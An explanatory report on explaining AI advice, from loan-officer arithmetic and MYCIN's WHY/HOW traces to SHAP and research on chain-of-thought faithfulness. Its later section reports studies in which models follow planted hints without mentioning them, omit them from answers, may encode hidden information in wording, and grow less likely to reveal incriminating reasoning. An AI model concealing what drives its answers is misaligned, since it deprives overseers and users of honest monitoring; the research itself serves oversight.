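Subtracting *a*(1 − *f*) from both sides gives (1 − *a*)*h* > *af*. Dividing by *f*(1 − *a*) gives the break-even condition:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The left side measures how well the user tells wrong advice from right, and the right side is the odds that the advice is right. If the program is right 95% of the time, the odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the user must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a piece of wrong advice as to reject a piece of right advice.

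The loan officer in the first section rejected 5% of right advice and corrected 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 8. The program was right 80% of the time, so the ratio had to be above 4 for checking to help. Checking raised accuracy from 80% to 84%. Suppose the bank buys a better program that is right 95% of the time, and the officer checks it just as well as before. Out of 2,000 recommendations, 1,900 are right and the officer rejects 95 of them. The other 100 are wrong and the officer corrects 40. Checking therefore adds 95 mistakes and removes 40, which lowers accuracy from 95% to about 92%. The bank would make fewer mistakes if the officer stopped checking.

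In simpler terms, overruling helps only if more than half of the recommendations the user overrules are wrong. With the old program, 8 of the 12 recommendations the officer overruled were wrong, compared with 40 of 135 with the new one.

| Program's accuracy | Ratio *h*/*f* needed | Most right advice that a user who corrects 40% of errors can reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
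| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.04% |

As advisers improve, the required ratio rises without limit. The user's own ratio may well fall, because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, leaving those that are harder to spot. At 99% accuracy, a user who corrects 40% of errors can reject only 4 right recommendations in every 1,000 without adding more errors than they remove. A tired officer could reach that limit by misreading a few files.

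By the same arithmetic, if an explanation helped the officer correct 60% of the 95% program's errors instead of 40%, accuracy would rise by one percentage point. That gain would disappear if the explanation also made the officer reject about one percentage point more of the right advice. When an adviser is usually right, an explanation therefore has to make people more suspicious of the advice that is likely to be wrong, because making them more suspicious in general will lower accuracy.

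Overruling a program with 95% accuracy can still help, because the 95% is an average. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 applications are ordinary, and the program gets 1,780 of them right. The other 200 come from people with irregular incomes, and it gets only 120 of those right. For overruling to improve accuracy, the officer would need a ratio above 89 on the ordinary applications but only above 1.5 on the irregular ones. If the officer defers on the ordinary cases and checks the irregular ones with the usual skill, the checks correct 32 errors and introduce 6, raising accuracy to 96.3%. The officer needs to know which kinds of application the program often gets wrong, and could learn that from a table of the developers' test results without understanding how the program works.

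Officers can also do better by overruling the program only for very good reasons. An officer who rejects advice only after finding a plain factual error, such as an income with a missing digit, might correct 10% of wrong advice while rejecting 0.1% of right advice. The ratio of those rates is 100, which is high enough to beat deference even when the program is 95% accurate, though the gain is less than half a percentage point. A trace explanation helps the officer find such errors because it shows which income figure the program used.

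The condition also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If they aren't, the required ratio has to be multiplied by the harm of rejecting right advice and divided by the harm of following wrong advice. For a program that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio falls to 0.19 if following wrong advice is 100 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Someone who rejected advice at random would have a ratio of 1 and would still do better than someone who always followed it, so nobody should follow such a program by default.

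Missile warning is an even more extreme case. Ireson-Paine's list of things that have set off false alarms includes swans, the rising moon and circuit errors during power cuts. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so the chance that the next one is right is presumably very small, however often the system is correct when it gives no warning. The odds on the right side of the condition are therefore close to zero, and acting on a false alarm could hardly do more harm. Michie's insistence on human judgement is easy to defend here, but becomes harder to defend as decisions become more routine and advisers more reliable. This does not affect Vredenburgh's argument, because she does not claim that explanations make decisions more accurate.

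### A proof that came before its explanation

So far the user has never known for certain that a particular piece of advice was right. In 2026 computer scientists faced a result that a machine had checked completely but people did not yet understand.

The result concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes it in terms of *n* switches, each of which can be on or off. Every rule names up to three of them and a position for each, and at least one must be in its named position. For example, a rule might require that either switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings to try. Cleverer methods reduce the work, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999, the time must still grow at least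 as fast as 2^(*δn*) for some fixed *δ* above zero, as if one always had to try every setting of some fixed fraction of the switches.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms' exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, after three scientists had spent ten days making it more readable, GeekWeek reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

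Even then, the proof needed further explanation. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says that an outside group would verify and explain it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, led the group with Ryan Williams of MIT. In November, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* retold OpenAI's argument using no algebra beyond school-level polynomials.

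A Lean check is much better evidence than a good track record, because it applies to the specific proof in question. Readers must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they can then accept the result without following the argument. Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, responded this way to another AI proof, of a theorem he had wanted to prove since 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct because it apparently has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. Michie's critics are clearly right about cases like these if the only question is whether to accept an answer.

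But researchers also had to work out what became of the hundreds of published results showing that some problem could not be solved quickly if the ETH was true. Brunner and colleagues showed that many survive almost unchanged if one relies instead on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The ETH had ruled out any method for colouring a network of *n* points with three colours whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1. To work this out, they needed to know the new algorithms' running time, which is part of the theorem, but they did not need to follow its proof.

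Other questions could be answered only by studying how the algorithm works. The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it doesn't establish how large a puzzle must be before the new method is faster than the old ones. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) analysed the algorithm's workings to estimate that size. It estimated that the family of algorithms it studied offers no gain on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The paper also found that a small change to the information the algorithm stores lets the same method count how many settings satisfy each possible number of rules. Someone who had only the certified theorem could not have made this change.

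Impagliazzo told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thought process, which he said is often worth more than the solution. That is a natural view for a researcher, whose next problem will differ from the last. A loan officer will probably put the next application through the same program, and has less use for understanding its methods until someone applies whom the program wasn't designed to assess.

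## How does an expert system answer when the user asks why?

MYCIN, Stanford's antibiotics adviser, answered "why" by translating its rules into English. When a doctor asked why it had requested a piece of information, the program found the rule that used that information and displayed it. The method was simple and often useful, but it left out much of what a person might mean by "why", and researchers soon tried to improve on it.

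### A rule and its certainty factor

MYCIN's Rule 009 identifies bacteria from their appearance. Laboratories treat a sample with a dye, Gram's stain, which divides most bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative. They also look at the shape, which may be round (a coccus) or long (a rod). In English, the rule is roughly:

- If the organism is gram-negative and a coccus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

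Inside the program, the rule was a short piece of LISP code. Scott and colleagues explain that the developers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, such as one that checks whether a feature has a certain value and one that records a conclusion. Each function had an English template with blanks, and the program could translate any rule, including a new one, by filling them in. Developers therefore had no separate explanations to keep up to date, as they would with canned text.

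The 0.8 is a certainty factor. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, describe a scale from −1, for something known to be false, to +1, for something known to be true. The factor in a rule is the strength of its conclusion when its conditions are definitely true. If they are less than certain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. When two pieces of evidence with positive factors *a* and *b* support the same conclusion, the program combines them as

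*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

Each new piece of evidence therefore closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In a session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor entered a certainty of 0.3 that an organism was *E. coli*, and three rules raised this to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. The last rule must have contributed about 0.42, since 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is about 0.74. These numbers are not probabilities, since *Bacteroides* ended up with 0.7 in the same session, although one organism could not be both.

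### From a goal to a question

Like the loan adviser in the first section, MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. In Scott and colleagues' main example, the goal is to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. The program tries each rule that can settle an organism's identity, one after another. Rule 009 fails because this organism is a rod. Rule 003 could still apply, but it needs the organism's category, meaning its family of bacteria.

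Finding the category then becomes a goal of its own. Rule 037 can assign an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and was caught outside hospital. The program has already established the first three conditions, but it has no rule for working out where the patient caught the infection, so it asks the doctor.

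The program records all this in a history tree. Each goal has an entry, which shows whether the program asked the doctor or tried rules, and why any rule failed. When a rule needs a new fact, the goal of finding that fact goes underneath. By the time the program asks about the hospital, which is its fifteenth question, the relevant part of the tree looks like this:

- Goal: identify the organism. Rule 009 has failed, and the program is trying Rule 003.
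  - Goal: find the organism's category. The program is trying Rule 037.
    - Goal: find out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. There are no rules for this, so the program asks question 15.

### Climbing with WHY and descending with HOW

Suppose the doctor doesn't see why the hospital matters and types WHY. The program first restates the question in full, so that the doctor can check how it has interpreted the word. Then it moves up one level in the tree and replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. Below this it displays Rule 037, separating the conditions it has established from the one it has yet to establish. The doctor can see that answering "no" would provide evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8) and slight evidence for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

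If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another level. It responds that the category is needed to identify the organism, and displays Rule 003, which compares the organism with the members of its category. The doctor can repeat the command to reach the topmost goal, which is to choose a treatment.

HOW goes down the tree. Each statement in an answer is numbered, and the doctor types HOW and the number of the statement to check. If the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). If the doctor asks about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

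A doctor who keeps asking HOW will usually reach answers that he or she gave the program, so HOW is a good way to find a mistyped laboratory result. It is less helpful for judging how strong the evidence is. The answer to WHY displays 0.8 for Rule 037, but the program is only 0.8 certain that the organism is facultative. Even if everything else is certain, the evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae comes to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. To find this out, the doctor would have to ask HOW about the right condition and multiply the two numbers.

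According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the earlier RULE command printed only the current rule. Randall Davis turned it into WHY and added the history tree and the HOW command. Each WHY normally showed one rule. Users could add a number to the command to get a summary of several rules, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that users seldom did this.

At the end of a session, doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, which the program interpreted using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. A doctor could ask why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program would look for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and report why each had failed. In Scott and colleagues' example there was only one, Rule 033, which failed because it required a coccus and the organism was a rod. A doctor who disagrees with the program may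 find this more useful than a list of the steps that led to its choice.

### What the rules left out

Clancey discovered the limits of these answers through his teaching program, GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), he recalls his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. MYCIN answered WHY by giving the rule that needed a fact and the goal that the rule served, but a student might want to know why the rule was true.

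Rule 543, for example, applies to patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking steroids. It gives evidence of 0.4 that *E. coli* is causing the infection, and weaker evidence for two other bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey called the causal reasons that justify a rule "support knowledge", and MYCIN contained none of it.

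Doctors who know the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. For example, a doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline only protects children's teeth may still prescribe the drug for a child whose infection could be fatal. Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, and according to newspapers, freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A rule based on travel to the valley would have failed, but a doctor who knew that travel mattered only because it exposed people to the fungus could have adapted.

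When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or gave their reasons slowly and tentatively. So the rule authors had not simply forgotten to write the reasons down. With practice, an expert goes directly from knowing that a patient takes steroids to suspecting certain bacteria, without thinking through the steps in between.

Clancey also noticed that a justification can be useful without being true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited the explanation, but the sign is still good. A student who believed the explanation would still make the right diagnosis, but could go wrong by applying the same reasoning elsewhere.

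MYCIN's answers also omitted its strategy. Rule 535 links alcoholism to certain bacteria, and its conditions include that the patient has meningitis, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The program displayed these conditions in the same way, so the patient's age looked like evidence about the bacteria. The rule's writers put the age condition before the alcoholism condition so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. They put meningitis before bacterial meningitis so that the program would settle the general question first, but the rule did not include this plan. Often there was no plan, and MYCIN just tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. The true answer to "Why did you ask about this first?" could then be that the rule had a lower number.

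The answers took little account of who was asking, either. MYCIN's developers found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what the program had learned about the patient and what the two had already discussed. Users had to spell out each question in full, because the program did not refer back to earlier ones. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* gives the example of MYCIN's advice to treat *Pseudomonas* with carbenicillin and a second antibiotic. The rule did not mention that the two drugs strengthen each other's effect. A specialist would already know this, but a novice would wonder why one drug wasn't enough.

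### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons for the code

Swartout thought the reasons disappeared when a programmer wrote the program, because the code needs only the instruction to reduce a dose, not the reason for it. His solution was XPLAIN, in which a computer wrote the advisory program and kept a record of why it had written each part. He tried it on the digitalis advisory program described in the second section.

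Swartout gave the Writer, the part of the system that produced the code, two kinds of knowledge. The domain model contained causal facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles contained general methods, such as checking for any finding that makes a drug's harmful effects worse and reducing the dose if it is present. Swartout compares the model to what medical students learn in class, and the principles to what they learn later by watching doctors on the wards.

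The Writer split the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then took the principle about harmful effects and searched the domain model for findings that matched. Low potassium and high calcium both matched, because each can cause the same disturbance as digitalis. The Writer therefore created separate steps to check potassium and calcium, each with a reduction in dose. It kept splitting goals until only basic operations remained, such as multiplying two numbers. The resulting tree of goals, which Swartout called the refinement structure, was still available after the program was complete.

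Suppose the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why". The explanation routines find the current step in the tree and start the answer with the goal above it, which is to anticipate digitalis poisoning. They then give the facts that matched the principle, that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect. They end with the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. When the program then asks about calcium, its explanation is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

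The sentences came from routines much like those in the old digitalis program, so Swartout credited the improvement mainly to the refinement structure. Such an explanation also can't diverge from the code, because the same reasons produced both. It can still be wrong if the domain model is wrong, and it can't justify a link that the model records as a bare fact.

To get these explanations, Swartout had to build an automatic programmer as well as the adviser. He first planned to write the refinement structure by hand because he feared automatic programming would be too hard. He later concluded that once he had represented the knowledge well enough to explain the program, generating the code was not much harder. He still set aside some difficult problems, such as choosing between alternative designs and backing out of dead ends. The Writer reproduced only the major portions of the old program,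 and XPLAIN covered just three conditions that make patients sensitive to digitalis. Upcoming surgery was not among them, so XPLAIN could not have answered the user in Swartout's trials who asked about a temporary reduction.

### NEOMYCIN: making the strategy explicit

Clancey wanted to teach students how to conduct a diagnosis, which required a program that could explain its choice of questions. *NEOMYCIN* describes how he and Letsinger took MYCIN's rules apart to build such a program. They kept the link between alcoholism and particular bacteria as a medical rule, but made the assumption that children are not alcoholics a separate rule about the world. A hierarchy of diseases recorded that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis. They put the plan for working through the possible diagnoses into metarules, which determine what the program does next.

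When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how the disease develops over time, one metarule tells the program to ask a question that distinguishes them. Metarules belong to tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and applying a metarule can start another task. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 30 tasks and 74 metarules. None of them mentioned medicine, so the same strategy might have worked in other fields.

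In NEOMYCIN, a user who keeps typing WHY gets explanations from progressively higher levels of the program's tree of tasks. Hasling and colleagues give the example of Mary, a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. After learning that the headache has lasted ten days, the program asks how severe it is. If the user types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characteristic feature of headaches. A second WHY brings up the task of considering new findings thoroughly, and a third brings up the task of identifying the main problem. The user can also request an abstract version, which gives the same reason without mentioning headaches.

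The explanations can show how strong the reason for a question is. The program asks whether Mary has a fever because fever is strongly associated with infection. Later, it asks about granulomas, which are small clumps of inflamed tissue, because a history of them makes tuberculosis more likely. If the user then types HOW, the program lists the rules it has already applied to test for tuberculosis, the rule it is applying now, and what it will do next.

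Clancey had to change MYCIN's strategy as well as describe it, because a clear account of how MYCIN worked through its rules in numerical order would have taught students little about diagnosis. NEOMYCIN follows up findings as they arrive and keeps a list of possible diagnoses, which is closer to what doctors do. In preliminary runs, its results were comparable to MYCIN's and it asked fewer questions, so making the program easier to explain does not seem to have made it worse.

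Clancey spent many hours with the original authors working out what their rules were for. He and Letsinger found that the hardest part of the work was turning records of how experts solved cases into a formal strategy. He warned that the approach might turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge", who would need considerable help.

Hasling and colleagues also learned that the explanations would omit any decision left in ordinary code. They had to rewrite two of MYCIN's basic functions, for collecting data and applying rules, as tasks and metarules. NEOMYCIN still could not justify the metarules themselves, and it relied on stored text for the causal reasons behind its medical rules. In trials, users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy, so the explanations were of limited use to complete beginners.

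### Fitting the answer to the user

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted its causal explanations to the user's expertise. Their main example is a chain of causes from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. The glands stimulate osteoclasts, cells that break down bone. This raises calcium in the blood and then in the urine, where stones can form.

The system's builder gives every concept in the chain a score for complexity and another for importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. For a user with expertise *e*, the program mentions concepts whose complexity is between *e* and *e* + 2, because simpler concepts are probably obvious to the user and harder ones may be confusing. The program also mentions any concept with an importance of at least *e* + 2, whatever its complexity, and always includes the first and last concepts in the chain.

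| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3? | Shown at expertise 6? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| More cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
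| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A user with expertise 3 learns only that overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. Asking for more detail raises the upper limit on complexity from 5 to 7, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. At expertise 6, high blood calcium is too simple to qualify by its complexity, but its importance of 8 is just enough to keep it in the explanation. By the same rule, a user who entered 7 would not see it, so a one-point difference in self-rating could remove one of the most important steps.

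The prototype could also explain why a conclusion was uncertain. Bilirubin, a pigment from broken-down blood cells, can show up in the fluid around a fetus. A user might ask why this suggests that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down. The program answers that this breakdown almost certainly puts bilirubin in the fluid, but that the mother's blood can also do so after an injury or an earlier test of the fluid. The user can then check whether the mother has had either. Given only a certainty factor of 0.8, the user would have known that there was some doubt but not the reason for it.

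All this depended on scores that the builders entered by hand. They also had to score the rules for complexity and write a short text for any mechanism they didn't want to break into steps. A concept's importance could vary with the subject. For example, complex biochemistry matters little for understanding hormone disorders, but equally complex biochemistry is essential for understanding diseases in which the body can't store or use sugar properly. The prototype had no English interface, so users had to type their questions in a fixed format. Wallis and Shortliffe illustrated it with sample dialogues but did not report a trial with doctors or students.

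### Why MYCIN's method outlasted the repairs

Each repair required builders to record knowledge that the program didn't need in order to give good advice, which probably helps explain why so few of them did it. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found only isolated work on explanation, which developers seldom used in real applications. Most expert systems at the time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had three decades earlier.

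Some researchers separated the explanation from the reasoning. Lacave and Diez describe REX, a prototype by Wick and Thompson, which took selected clues about how an expert system had reached its result and built a new account around them. Its designers pointed out that people who explain how they solved a problem don't describe every step, and sometimes add arguments they hadn't used. An account like this can be shorter and clearer than a trace, and it can include the support knowledge that MYCIN lacked. But a doctor who finds a mistake in it can't tell whether the advice is wrong too.

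## Do the reasons an AI adviser gives match what produced its advice?

MYCIN's traces were often unhelpful, but there was little reason to doubt their accuracy, because the program displayed the rules it had just run. A classifier made of thousands of weights has no such rules to display. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but a complex model needs a second, simpler model to explain it. That simpler model can differ from the one it explains.

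### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, explains a single prediction by giving each input a share of it. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members.

The loan classifier in the first section put an applicant's chance of default at 31%. Suppose its estimate for someone average in every respect is 12%. SHAP divides the difference of 19 percentage points among the applicant's repayment ratio, time in the job and postcode. In its simplest version, it starts with the average applicant and replaces the average values with the real ones, one at a time. If the repayment ratio goes first, then time in the job, then postcode, the estimate rises by 9 points to 21%, by 7 to 28%, and by 3 to 31%.

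In a different order they add different amounts. If time in the job goes first, it adds only 1 point, because this classifier treats a new job as a serious risk mainly when repayments are high. SHAP therefore takes the average over every possible order:

| Order in which the real values go in | Repayment ratio | Time in job | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio, job, postcode | 9 | 7 | 3 |
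| Ratio, postcode, job | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Job, ratio, postcode | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Job, postcode, ratio | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Postcode, ratio, job | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Postcode, job, ratio | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The three values add up to 19, which accounts for the whole difference between the starting 12% and the final estimate. The cruder method in the first section gave 14, 6 and 3, which add up to 23, more than that difference. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing up a prediction has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs.

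The averages don't show how the inputs work together. An officer who reads that time in the job added 4 points might expect it to add 4 for the next applicant too, but it would add much less for somebody with few debts. The shares are also hard to compute exactly when there are many inputs. Three inputs give only eight combinations of real and average values, but 20 give over a million, so programs have to approximate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume the inputs are unrelated. Inputs are usually related, so putting an average time in the job into a 19-year-old's application may create a teenager with eleven years' service, and the classifier's estimate for this impossible person then affects the shares.

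### Where an LLM's reasons come from

An LLM can write its own explanation. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each pass through the network calculates the next piece of text from all the text so far, so the working can affect the answer, much as a person doing long multiplication depends on the figures already on the paper. But the working never includes the calculations inside each pass. Developers may also reward a model in training only for its final answers, which does not directly reward accurate working.

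Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which the text can fail to match the computation, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may have settled on an answer as soon as it processed the question, and then produced text to support it. Researchers test for this by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.
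- The model may need the extra passes that come with writing more text, although the words don't reflect what it calculates in them. Researchers delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes.
- The choice of words may carry hidden information. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the companies reported a full set of such tests.

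### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where the chain of thought mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch and 50 of them come with a mention of the hint, the rate is 25%.

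In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the position of the right answers, could sway a model without appearing in its explanation. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models that write out long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so users can't assume that a long explanation is a faithful one.

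Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought included an acknowledgement of the hint in about 70% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with little relation to size. It was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, and highest (79.4%) when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

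DeepSeek-R1's rate of mentioning hints was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the rate in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them, but the result also depends on how mentions are judged. Young's main judge, another LLM, put the overall rate at 70%. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three LLMs, put it at 83%.

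*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a rerun of Chen's test at Redwood Research, found the same problem. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to Chen's, while a newer one rated the same transcripts as far more faithful. In one transcript, R1 worked through a contract law problem and added that the answer key in the question agreed with its choice. One judge counted this as relying on the hint, and the other as mere confirmation. A single percentage from these tests therefore means little, but comparisons that use the same hints and the same judge are more informative.

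The rerun covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its newer models seemed to ignore hints, but every model in the rerun still followed some. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All 30 models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, which is encouraging because users most need to catch wrong advice. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without any hint. For the newest models, the judge could read only a summary of the chain of thought, because the companies don't release the original. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of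 thought.

Users often see only the final answer, which leaves out more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports separate searches for hint-related words in the chain of thought and in the answer, across 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the chain of thought, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have seen no hint-related words in about two-thirds of cases. Keyword searches can miscount, because a word such as "source" can appear for other reasons, but this is unlikely to explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose chain of thought contained hint-related words in 93% of 819 cases and whose answer contained them in none.

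Medical advice shows a similar pattern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, with hints naming a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

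In a second test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the information in the question that matched each step of a model's reasoning. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a good diagnosis often rests on several findings and can stay the same when any one of them is removed.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still report the rest of the working. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that many supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful under other tests. Models also mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when they had room to write more. A hint can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned, for instance by making the model look harder for points in favour of option A, which then do lead to the answer.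 *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a model has little need to repeat a hint when its working is short and the hint is nearby in the question.

This is a fair defence of the explanation as a record of steps. But it doesn't help users much, because if they learn only the points in favour of A, they still don't know why the model searched for those points.

If a model can act on a hint only after a long calculation, it may have to write the calculation down, which would reveal the hint's influence. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models and found that it generally held. But an adviser needs no calculation to respond to an applicant's name or religion. The protection may also be shrinking, since Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing anything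 out first.

Users can also ask whether something in particular influenced the advice. In more than 9,000 trials reported in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) found that models almost never mentioned a hint unprompted but said they had noticed it when asked directly. However, noticing a hint is different from relying on it, and users have to suspect a particular influence before they can ask about it.

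### Should high-stakes programs be readable instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making serious decisions shouldn't depend on post hoc explanations. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that always matched the original model could replace it. If the explanations match the model 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% to ignore.

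Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. An explanation can therefore predict a program's output well and still give the wrong reasons for it. The version of SHAP in the loan example avoids this mistake, because changing an input that the classifier doesn't use can't change its estimate.

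Rudin would use models that people can read in the first place. One such model predicts an arrest within two years if any of three rules applies: the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A defendant's lawyer can see that the first of the three rules depends on sex, and object to it.

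Defenders of post hoc explanations usually begin with the accuracy of complex models, which Lundberg and Lee say often achieve the best results on large modern datasets. Rudin denies that this is generally true for data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and readable models helped her colleagues find mistakes in the data. She accepts that readability is much harder to define for images. A bank that scores applicants on 20 columns of figures should therefore try a readable model first, but it has no obvious readable substitute for an LLM that can interpret an applicant's letter about a period of illness.

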